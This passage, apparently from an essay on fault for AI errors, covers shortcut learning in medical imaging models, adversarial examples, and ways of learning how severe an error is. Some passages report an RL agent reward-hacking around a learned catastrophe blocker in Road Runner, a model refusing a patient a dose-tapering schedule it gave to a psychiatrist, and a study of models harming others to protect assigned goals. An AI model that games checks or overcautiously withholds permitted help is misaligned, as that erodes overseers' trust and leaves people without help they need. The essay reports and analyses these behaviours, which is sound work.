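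Herzberg's crossing broke Arizona law, but that didn't make it unforeseeable. The median had a brick path that looked like a walkway, and four signs told people not to cross there, which suggests that some did. On one day that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists using a stretch of about 500 feet. An event nearby probably raised the number, and no pedestrian had been injured there in ten years, so the risk on any one trip was small. But the car was on its second loop of an established test route, which Uber could have studied in advance.

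### Unknown unsafe scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's sensors or software are not good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Manufacturers are supposed to redesign the vehicle to handle known unsafe scenarios, and to search for unknown unsafe ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A first version appeared in 2019, so Uber could not have followed it before its 2018 crash in Tempe.

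An input is unknown in the sense that matters here only if a careful search would have missed it. If it were enough that the maker hadn't thought of it, a company could excuse more of its errors by searching less carefully. Uber's design may not have accounted for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, but any driver could have named that danger, so a careful search would clearly have found it.

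Any search will miss some scenarios, but a maker of self-driving cars can estimate how often they will arise by counting the kinds of encounter that appear only once in its logs. If 10,000 logged encounters include 50 such kinds, about 0.5% of future encounters will be of a kind not in the log, provided that future driving resembles past driving. The maker can't know what those encounters will be, but it can design the car to slow down when it can't identify what is ahead.

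## Shortcuts and adversarial examples as hard cases

A model can fail on an input that looks ordinary because it relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicted the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. It can also fail because somebody altered the input, often imperceptibly, to mislead it, which makes the input an adversarial example. Both kinds of error look inexcusable because a person would usually get the same input right, but different tests of fault lead to different conclusions about them.

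### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the positions changed. Shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and position each separated the stars from the moons in the training pictures, and nothing in the data showed which of these the designers wanted the network to use.

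The same thing happened with chest X-rays. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used images from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, to train a network to detect pneumonia. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the network scored the one with pneumonia higher 93.1% of the time on new images from those two systems, but only 81.5% of the time on 3,807 images from a third system, in Indiana.

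Much of the network's 93.1% score came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so a rule based only on where each image came from would have scored 86.1%. The network scored 80.5% within Mount Sinai and 73.3% within NIH. Networks trained on each system alone did about as well (80.2% and 75.0%).

Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. A further network separated Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients with no mistakes in 6,254 images. Only afterwards, when the researchers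 looked through the images, did they find that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one department stored its images with the colours inverted.

To see whether the difference in disease rates had encouraged the shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, always with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both systems had a 5% rate, the network scored 73.9% on new images from them and 73.2% in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 89.9% and 64.1%. A maker who looked only at the first score would have picked the model that did worse at a new hospital. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are uncertain by about nine points either way.)

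### Whose fault is a cue that works?

A model can be right to take the hospital into account. Suppose a faint shadow is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. At Mount Sinai's rate, a patient with the shadow has a 61% chance of pneumonia, and at NIH's rate about 3.5%. The best rule for the pooled data therefore uses the hospital, as would a doctor who knew both places. In Indiana, where the rate was 1.0%, the right figure is about 3%. But if an Indiana scanner leaves the same traces as one of Mount Sinai's, the rule that was best in training gives 61%.

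The model could not have learned this, since the training images contain no information about what those traces mean in Indiana. If anyone was careless, it was the people who pooled the images, because they knew that the images came from two very different groups of patients and could have known whether the model would be used on a third. They could have balanced the disease rates, though this would have lowered the internal score. A designer can also exclude some shortcuts by choosing a suitable hypothesis class. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns anywhere in an image, could not have learned to tell stars from moons by position.

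The COVID-19 detectors of 2020 were a more extreme case. Several groups took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negatives from another, so anything that differed between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positives came from a collection of 408 images that other researchers had gathered from publications and websites, and their negatives came from an NIH collection of 112,120. They then repeated the experiment with two collections from a single region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts.

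In both of DeGrave and colleagues' experiments, the networks ranked a positive image above a negative one more than 99% of the time on new images from the same sources. On images from the other experiment's sources, they did so 76% and 70% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the networks lost about half of their apparent skill in one experiment and about 60% in the other. When the researchers replaced the left-right marker on one negative X-ray with the marker from a positive one, the network's estimate of the chance of COVID rose from about one in a million to roughly even.

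The three worked at the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the finished study, the school said that the models ignored clinically significant signs and relied on text markers and the patient's position (Allen School, 2021).

Testing at an outside hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a model that relied on either could do well there for the wrong reason. Zech and colleagues describe a worse case, in which X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the drain that doctors insert to treat them. A model that looks for the drain could score well at many hospitals but miss the untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

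The pneumonia study had warned the makers of COVID detectors two years before the pandemic, and by January 2020 there was a partial remedy. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reported that training a pneumonia model to ignore the direction of the X-ray beam improved its results at outside hospitals. But no such method can make a model ignore an image's source if all the positive images come from one collection, because the model would then have to ignore the diagnosis too. The makers needed different data, which were hard to get in the first months of the pandemic. This difficulty is a fair excuse for building a poor prototype, but a weak one for using it on patients.

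Shortcuts also occur outside X-ray analysis. Geirhos and colleagues cite a system that produced plausible image captions without using the images, and a language model that seemed to reason but whose accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed superficial patterns from the test. They also argue that collecting far more data is not enough to remove shortcuts, because very large datasets have systematic biases too.

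### How an adversarial example works

To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts with an image that the model classifies correctly. The attacker works out, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would push the model towards a wrong answer, and changes every pixel slightly in that direction. Researchers usually cap the change at some ε, often 8 on a scale of 255 brightness levels. The model's risk under attack is then

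E[max ℓ(h(X + δ), Y)],

where δ is the alteration and the maximum is over all alterations no larger than ε.

Tiny changes to an image can matter because they add up. Suppose a model scores a small colour image by multiplying each of its 49,152 brightness values by 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Changing every value by one level, up or down at random, typically moves the score by about 2, while changing every value by one level in the direction the attacker wants moves it by about 490.

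Real networks are less simple, and researchers disagree about why they are so easy to fool. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons: no robust rule exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The first three would excuse the learner, but the fourth would not if a better algorithm could have been found.

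### Useful patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples fool models because the models use patterns that do predict the answer. In a task with two possible answers, Y = 1 and Y = −1, a feature f (any number computed from the image X) is useful if the average E[Y f(X)] is clearly above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not.

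Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that an existing network misclassified it as some other class, then relabelled the picture with that wrong class. To a person, nearly the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures. When every class always received the same wrong label, so that the features a person could see predicted the wrong class, the figure was 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in natural photographs.

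On this account, an adversarial example resembles a failed shortcut, because the cue works on ordinary images until an attacker breaks its link with the answer. Ilyas and colleagues call the phenomenon a "human" one, because a model can classify an image by a pattern invisible to people just as well as by a tail or a pair of ears.

### When the best rule is itself easy to fool

If the invisible patterns are informative enough, even the Bayes-optimal rule may be vulnerable. Suppose one pixel always has brightness 100 in X-rays of healthy patients but is equally likely to have any of the 256 possible values in X-rays of sick patients. If half the patients are sick, a patient with a value of 100 is 99.6% likely to be healthy, and one with any other value is certainly sick. The Bayes-optimal rule uses that pixel and makes about two errors per 1,000 patients. But an attacker can change the diagnosis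 from healthy to sick by changing the pixel from 100 to 101.

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, prove general conditions under which the optimal classification rule is vulnerable or robust to adversarial examples. It is vulnerable if one class hardly varies in some direction while the other varies a lot. It is robust, however many pixels the images have, if the classes vary equally little in their least variable directions and are far enough apart.

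They then asked whether networks learn the robust rule when it is the best one. They fitted a statistical model to real photographs of faces and digits and generated new images from it. This gave them 15 tasks with a known optimal rule, such as telling smiling faces from others. An attacker had to change a picture by 3.14 units on average to fool the optimal rule about a smile, which visibly altered the face. A change of 0.86 units was enough to fool a convolutional network, and changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible. The networks were accurate but easily fooled on all 15 tasks, and training on up to a million images did not help.

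An older method, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, did much better on the same images. It looks for a boundary that leaves a wide margin between the classes, and fooling it took a change of 2.23. For these tasks, a robust rule existed and a known method came close to it with the same data, so the networks' errors were avoidable. This doesn't mean makers should have switched methods. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the support vector machine was on average 7% less accurate than the network on unaltered pictures, and Richardson and Weiss explicitly do not recommend returning to it.

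A rule can also be optimal but needlessly fragile. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* notes that a Bayes-optimal rule can have adversarial examples if the data leave some possible inputs uncovered, because its outputs on those inputs don't affect its accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows how ordinary training can produce such a rule. If some pixels never vary in the training images, the weights on them don't affect accuracy, and training may leave them at their random starting values. An attacker can exploit those weights, even though they could have been set to zero without losing accuracy.

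### Whether robust learning takes too long

Bubeck and colleagues think a shortage of data is unlikely to explain adversarial examples. They prove that if a robust rule exists among a finite set of candidates, the number of training examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Squaring the number of candidates therefore only doubles the number of training examples needed.

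Finding a robust rule can take too much computation even when a modest number of examples would identify it. They construct a task that has such a rule, and that a simple linear rule also solves easily. The robust difference between the classes lies in a few directions out of a great many, so averages over the data hardly reveal it. Any learner that works from such averages, as most common methods do, would need exponentially many of them to find the robust rule. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to every efficient learner, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

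This proves that limited computation can be a valid excuse for an error, but not that it excuses an image classifier, because the task in the proof was built to be hard, like the earlier tree with a hidden route. Bubeck and colleagues mention that people seem to classify images robustly, and the support vector machine learned fairly robust rules for faces without extraordinary computation.

### Two kinds of weakness

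Ilyas and Richardson give conflicting accounts of whether fragile patterns in the data make networks easy to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove these patterns from CIFAR-10, and a network trained normally on the resulting data was much harder to fool. In Richardson and Weiss's symmetric data, the optimal rule did not rely on such patterns, yet the networks were still vulnerable.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, offer a way to reconcile them. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an image altered to fool the original also changed the copies' answers. If it did, the alteration had probably changed a pattern that predicts the class; otherwise, it had exploited a blind spot of that one network, which they call an adversarial bug. Small alterations were often bugs, while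 larger ones mostly used predictive patterns. They also found that the supposedly cleaned dataset still contained fragile patterns. When images were altered by up to 8 levels, a network trained normally on this dataset was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for one trained on altered images (adversarial training).

The distinction matters for fault because bugs are easier to guard against. Images designed to fool one network but not its copies lost their effect about 86% of the time when the researchers randomly flipped, cropped or slightly rotated them and shifted their colours, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. A maker could therefore remove many bugs by checking several versions of an image or comparing the outputs of several copies of the model, at least until attackers learned to fool all of them at once.

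### Altered images can mislead people too

A model's errors would be easier to excuse if careful people made the same ones. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) chose alterations that fooled many different models and showed the altered images to people for a limited time. The alterations influenced how people classified the images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) goes further, using images on the border between two of a network's answers to manipulate what people perceive.

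People can also partly see what a model responds to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images, and did much better than chance on most of them. But guessing the computer's label is different from believing it. A careful radiologist can also take more than a glance, so the results with hurried viewers show at most that a hurried person might err.

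The model's new answer may sometimes be right. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that when alterations within the usual limit of 8 levels fooled one unusually robust model, they fairly often changed what people saw as well. Standard tests count every such case as a failure of the model.

More often, people don't notice the alteration. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looked at 25 normal images and 25 altered to mislead models that process both pictures and text. They knew that some were altered, yet they identified only 42% of the altered ones, and 27.4% when the changes were half as large. A hospital therefore can't count on staff to spot tampering, though they may still catch the wrong diagnosis if they read the image themselves.

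A broader question is whether people and models fail on the same items. Equal accuracy doesn't settle this. If a person and a model are each right on 80% of images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Error consistency measures agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

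If they agree in this sense on 76% of the images, κ is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same images. Measuring κ takes careful experiments with people. For *LAION-C* (2025), 19 students saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories.

According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), studies comparing people with models on altered or distorted images generally find systematic differences, whether or not the people have limited time. Making a model harder to fool doesn't guarantee that it sorts images as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states.

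Low error consistency between a model and people weakens the excuse that a careful person would have made the same mistake, and it makes human checking more valuable. If a model and a doctor each miss 10% of tumours and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If they always miss the same tumours, the doctor's check catches none of the model's misses. So a maker whose model makes errors unlike a doctor's has less of an excuse for leaving the doctor out.

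### How well defences work now

Adversarial training is still among the most widely used defences, but it gives only partial protection. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes the 98 models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, published between 2018 and 2024, and compares their accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of ordinary models. It reports a hidden loss of accuracy in the defended models.

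Makers' own tests have often overstated how well their defences work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, reports that when more than 50 defended models were tested with a standard set of attacks, most of the earlier evaluations proved to have overstated robustness by over 10 percentage points. It also cites a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which the models did worse than random guessing when judged by the worst attack. A maker who has tested a model against one kind of alteration therefore has little evidence about how it handles others.

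### Three questions that give different answers

One can judge an error from a shortcut or an adversarial example by asking whether the best rule for the training data would have made it, whether a careful person would have made it, and whether the system's makers already knew about this kind of failure.

| Error | Would the best rule err? | Would a careful person err? | Was this kind of failure known? |
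|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model relies on the hospital, 2018 | Yes | No | In general, but not yet shown for X-rays |
| COVID model relies on the left-right marker, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Altered image, where one class varies much less in some direction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Altered image, where the optimal rule is robust | No | No | Yes |
| Alteration that also changes what people see | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |

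For the COVID model, the first answer excuses the learner and the other two count against its maker. These answers are compatible. A radiologist knows that a left-right marker has nothing to do with COVID, but the learner had no way to find out, so it is unfair to hold the learner to a radiologist's standard. The maker can fairly be held to it, having had the radiologist's knowledge and the chance to use it when choosing the data. The 2018 pneumonia model is more excusable because Zech and colleagues found no earlier study of whether such networks worked at outside hospitals, although researchers in other fields had long known about biased datasets.

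When an image has been altered and the optimal rule is robust, the error counts against the learner as well, but that doesn't by itself make the maker negligent. Adversarial examples have been widely known in the field for over a decade, so no maker can call them unforeseeable, but negligence under Hand's formula also depends on the burden of taking a precaution. Suppose a defence stops 60% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, but adds two percentage points of error on ordinary images. Over 10,000 images, the defence causes 200 extra errors. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence is worth having only if more than about 333 of the 10,000 images would otherwise be attacked successfully.

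Few hospitals face anywhere near that many altered X-rays, so a hospital that controls who can change its images may be reasonable to leave out the defence. A company that filters fraudulent documents may well face that many altered files, and leaving out the defence could then be careless. This distinction doesn't apply to shortcuts, which fail in ordinary use without any attacker.

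## Learning which errors are severe when nobody has labelled them

Every cost-weighted test of an error depends on how bad the error is. The earlier examples assumed that a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for flagging a patient at 1%. Suppose the right figure is 999, so the threshold should be 0.1%. A model still using 99 clears the 800 patients with clear X-rays, each of whom has a 0.5% chance of cancer. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the model calculates that clearing them does 4 × 99 = 396 units, less than the 796 from flagging them all. With the right figure, clearing them does 3,996 units, about five times the harm of flagging them, even though the model's probabilities were correct and it applied the rule correctly.

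A severity label shows a learner how much harm an error would do. These labels are scarce because somebody has to either judge the harm in advance or wait for it to happen.

### Labels that arrive after the harm

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) studies a program that learns by trial and error and receives a signal after each catastrophic action. The program stores the situation and the action in a table, called a shield, which blocks that action if the same situation recurs. It therefore makes each catastrophic mistake at most once. Several programs can share a table, so a fleet of cars would make each mistake only once in total.

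One test used a grid where reaching a goal earned 10 points and stepping on lava lost 1,000. About 94% of the grids had no lava, but there were 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava, and the program could not generalise from one to another. With a shield, the program learned the best route. Ten programs sharing a table learned it about ten times faster than ten with separate tables.

A system that makes each mistake only once can still make a great many if there are many possible mistakes. Shperberg and colleagues cite a Waymo video of an elderly woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck, a situation a car may never meet again. No situation on a real road recurs exactly, so a table of past situations would never block an action. A model trained on the table could recognise similar situations, but it might also block safe actions or fail to block past mistakes.

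The label is also hard to assign. If a car skids off an icy bend, the mistake may have been going too fast ten seconds earlier, when the driver could still have slowed down. Shperberg and colleagues assume the program receives the right label, and suggest experts could supply it after an investigation, as they do for aviation accidents. An operator whose car repeats a mistake that investigators have already labelled has little excuse, but the method doesn't help judge the first occurrence.

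### Copying a human overseer

A person who can foresee a catastrophe can label it before it happens. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch a program learn Atari games for about four and a half hours and block any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A classifier trained on those decisions then replaced the human and blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

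An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier had failed badly. A player can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by struggling through the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote instead. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Hand's formula weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm it prevents, and few precautions prevent so much harm for so little effort.

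Penalising catastrophes without blocking them taught the program to avoid most of them, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because it kept losing what it had learned about the penalties. Even after a program had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

The main obstacle is the overseer's time, which Saunders and colleagues calculate as

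time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days, because a safer system produces fewer examples of what it must not do in the same amount of time.

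The overseer must also recognise the danger in time. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that could be prevented by changing course at the last moment. But when an X-ray model clears a patient, an overseer can't tell from the output alone that a tumour will appear nine months later.

### Inferring limits from what experts avoid

The actions experts avoid give some evidence about which errors are severe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that use demonstrations of expert behaviour to infer the unstated constraints experts obey. A typical method takes safe demonstrations and a reward function describing what the expert was trying to achieve, and returns a set of forbidden situations. If the expert passed up a highly rewarding option, the method infers that a constraint ruled it out. For example, if delivery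 drivers always make a ten-minute detour around a bridge, the bridge is probably off limits.

People can provide these data without causing accidents. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies the idea to a quadcopter that has to avoid collisions. But *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and tries to reduce that number by generating the most informative ones.

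The inference can go wrong if the reward function is incomplete. For example, the drivers may avoid the bridge because of a toll that the reward function leaves out. A learned constraint may also not suit a different machine, as *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) points out. The method learns where failure becomes unavoidable, which depends on how the machine moves. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop, so a careful driver at that speed stays at least that far from a cliff edge. A loaded lorry travelling at the same speed but braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 38 metres, and would go over the edge if it relied on the car's limit.

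Even a correct constraint only marks an action as forbidden. It doesn't distinguish an action that leads to a fine from one that kills somebody.

### Unexpected lava

Designers also reveal what matters to them when they write down a system's objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating that objective as evidence of what the designer wants, but only for the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her objective includes no penalty for it.

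Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice's objective gives each step a penalty of 1 and adds an extra penalty for grass. A short route takes four steps, two of them across lava, and a longer one takes ten steps on dirt. The short route's total penalty is 4 and the long one's is 10, so a robot that takes her objective literally drives into the lava.

Inverse reward design instead works out which true objectives could have led Alice to write the one she did. It assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in training:

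P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is the average reward, measured by the true objective, that a robot would earn in the training environment by following the stated objective, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing objectives. Alice's objective is good evidence about grass because the training environment contained grass. Since there was no lava, V is the same whatever the true penalty for lava, so her objective is no evidence about that penalty.

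Suppose the robot's starting assumption is that each step on lava is equally likely to cost an extra 100, cost nothing extra or earn a bonus of 100. The short route then costs 204, 4 or −196. The average is 4, so a robot that minimised the average cost would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one, because 10 is better than 204. (*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes an alternative that favours actions whose reward varies little across the possible objectives.)

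In simulations with lava on 5% of the test map, the robot entered lava less often with this method than when it followed its given objective literally. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. It then had to both find an objective over the raw sensor readings that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels and work out how uncertain to be about that objective. The method also needs a set of possible objectives that includes something close to the true one. It makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

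### Asking people how bad an error is

A more obvious approach is to ask people to rate errors, but they tend to agree more about which errors are worse than about how bad each one is. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four raters with experience of disability judged 175 requests that might lead a language model to harm disabled people. They ranked the types of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their agreement on severity was only 0.43 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect.

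Kim and colleagues kept separate severity ratings for how urgently someone must respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. An error can rate high on one and low on another, as when dangerous physical advice has no legal consequences or denying someone the vote causes no physical danger. Hand's formula uses a single figure for loss, so somebody has to decide how to combine such ratings.

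Medical raters also have trouble agreeing on how severe an error is. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), agreement beyond chance was 0.86 on whether an answer was accurate but 0.37 on how severe its harm was. In *RadMatch* (2026), agreement among experts reviewing body CT reports was 0.69 on the total number of errors and 0.40 on the number of significant ones. Severity ratings also depend on which errors are counted. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), a radiologist judged that 48 of 100 AI-written chest X-ray reports posed an immediate risk to the patient, but only 36 did when mistakes about devices such as tubes and pacemakers were excluded.

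Many disagreements between raters are small. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that raters most often disagreed about whether an output was harmless or mildly harmful, and almost never about whether it was harmless or extremely harmful. But a one-step disagreement between "moderate" and "severe" could change the loss tenfold. Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a white rater. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes one image that some groups rated mostly harmless and others completely harmful.

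Counting a harm as severe only when every rater agrees reduces noise, but it undercounts severe harms. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had three doctors rate each of 4,249 actions that might follow a medical consultation. On 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three ratings fell within a three-point range on a nine-point scale. The researchers still considered judgments of severe harm noisy, so they counted a harm as severe only if all three doctors did. If each doctor independently recognises 80% of severe harms, all three will recognise only 51% of them.

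### Asking language models instead

Language models can rate far more errors than doctors can, but they often treat harmless differences as serious. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In half the pairs, one report contained a clinically significant error, and in the rest the differences were harmless. GPT-5.1 caught 98.5% of the significant errors but recognised only 42.5% of the harmless differences as harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 91.5% of the errors and recognised 84% of the harmless differences. Asking the models to list the differences before judging them raised GPT-5.1's score on harmless differences to 69.5% but lowered Claude's to 51%. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model caught over 90% of the counselling replies that experts considered harmful, yet its agreement with them beyond chance was below 0.4.

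A model can be consistent about severity without providing the number that a threshold needs. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) asked models which of two harms was worse and fitted the answers to a single scale, whose order matched 98% of the comparisons. Each harm j has a position v_j on the scale, and the probability that the model picks harm j over harm k is about

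1 / (1 + e^(v_k − v_j)).

The distance between two harms on the scale measures how reliably the model ranks one as worse than the other. If the model ranks a death above a broken leg as reliably as it ranks a broken leg above a bruise, the two gaps will be equal. Their size doesn't show whether a death is ten or ten thousand times as bad as a broken leg.

Agreement between raters can also hide a shared mistake. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) measured harm from what medical answers leave out. In one case, a patient had ten days of an anti-anxiety drug left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but provided one when the question came from a psychiatrist. A structured evaluation found harm by omission in 551 answers to such questions, but a second model scored 477 of those as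 having none. Two doctors using the second model's rubric agreed with that model about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras concludes that the rubric caused the second model to miss the harm, so a more skilled rater using it would make the same mistake.

### Why the data run out

Ratings cover only the errors that somebody has seen or imagined, and the worst ones may be too rare to turn up in testing. If a system fails independently with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 470,000 with one.

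A maker who doesn't know how severe an error is can't know how much testing is enough, because the severity determines how low the error rate must be. The hospital's 200-per-case check, if perfect, was worth buying only when the error rate exceeded 1 in 2,500, and 7,500 trials without a failure would rule out a rate that high. If an error cost 50 million instead of 500,000, the check would be worth buying at any rate above 1 in 250,000, and ruling that out would take 750,000 trials without a failure.

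The same bound applies to severity labels. If raters have judged 3,000 errors and found none catastrophic, up to 1 error in 1,000 could still be catastrophic. If a catastrophe is 100,000 times as bad as an ordinary error, catastrophes at that rate could make the average error about 100 times as harmful as the average in the sample.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to measure rare harms with far fewer trials. The method draws answers from an altered model that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each answer to correct for the difference. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 100 under the altered model and 1 in a million under the real one, it counts as 1/10,000 of an answer. Something still has to judge which answers are harmful, and the method can miss a harm that the altered model rarely produces.

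### When not knowing the stakes is an excuse

How much a maker should spend to learn an error's severity depends on how severe it might be, which the maker doesn't know. Hiring a toxicologist to study a drug combination is sensible if the combination might kill and wasteful if the worst it might cause is a mild rash. Investigating whether to hire the toxicologist raises the same question. This makes it hard for a maker to argue that misjudging severity was reasonable because learning more would have cost too much.

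The maker can stop this regress by using a range of severities. Suppose an X-ray shows an unfamiliar shadow, and missing the disease behind it could be 10 to 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for flagging is then between 0.1% and 9%. The AI should flag a patient whose risk is above 9% and clear one whose risk is below 0.1%, wherever in that range the true severity falls.

For a patient with a 1% risk, the best decision does depend on how severe a missed case is. Measured in false alarms, the expected harm from flagging is 0.99. The expected harm from clearing is 0.1 if a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and 10 if it is 1,000 times as bad. If flagging is the wrong choice, it adds at most 0.89 to the expected harm, while wrongly choosing to clear could add 9.01. If 10 and 1,000 are the only possibilities, flagging is better unless 10 is at least about ten times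 as likely as 1,000.

Uncertainty about an error's severity is usually a reason for more care, in proportion to what might be at stake, because high severities dominate the average even if they are fairly unlikely. A maker may be excused for not knowing that the severity was 1,000, but not for acting as if it were certainly 10.

The objection is that almost anything might conceivably lead to disaster, so a system this cautious would never act. If the severity of a false alarm is 1, a one-in-a-million chance that a miss is a billion times as bad adds 1,000 to the miss's average severity. A slightly more extreme guess would make the hospital flag everybody. In Shperberg and colleagues' lava experiment, a risk-averse algorithm similarly learned to hardly move. When the goal's position varied, every algorithm except the one with a shield stopped moving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe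 a version of their method in which the robot tends to stay where it is when the possible rewards vary widely.

Doing nothing is often harmful in medicine, even if it may be harmless on a grid. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems they tested. Over 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions. Gringras argues that if training punishes harmful statements heavily but harmful omissions barely, refusal becomes the best strategy for an unsure model.

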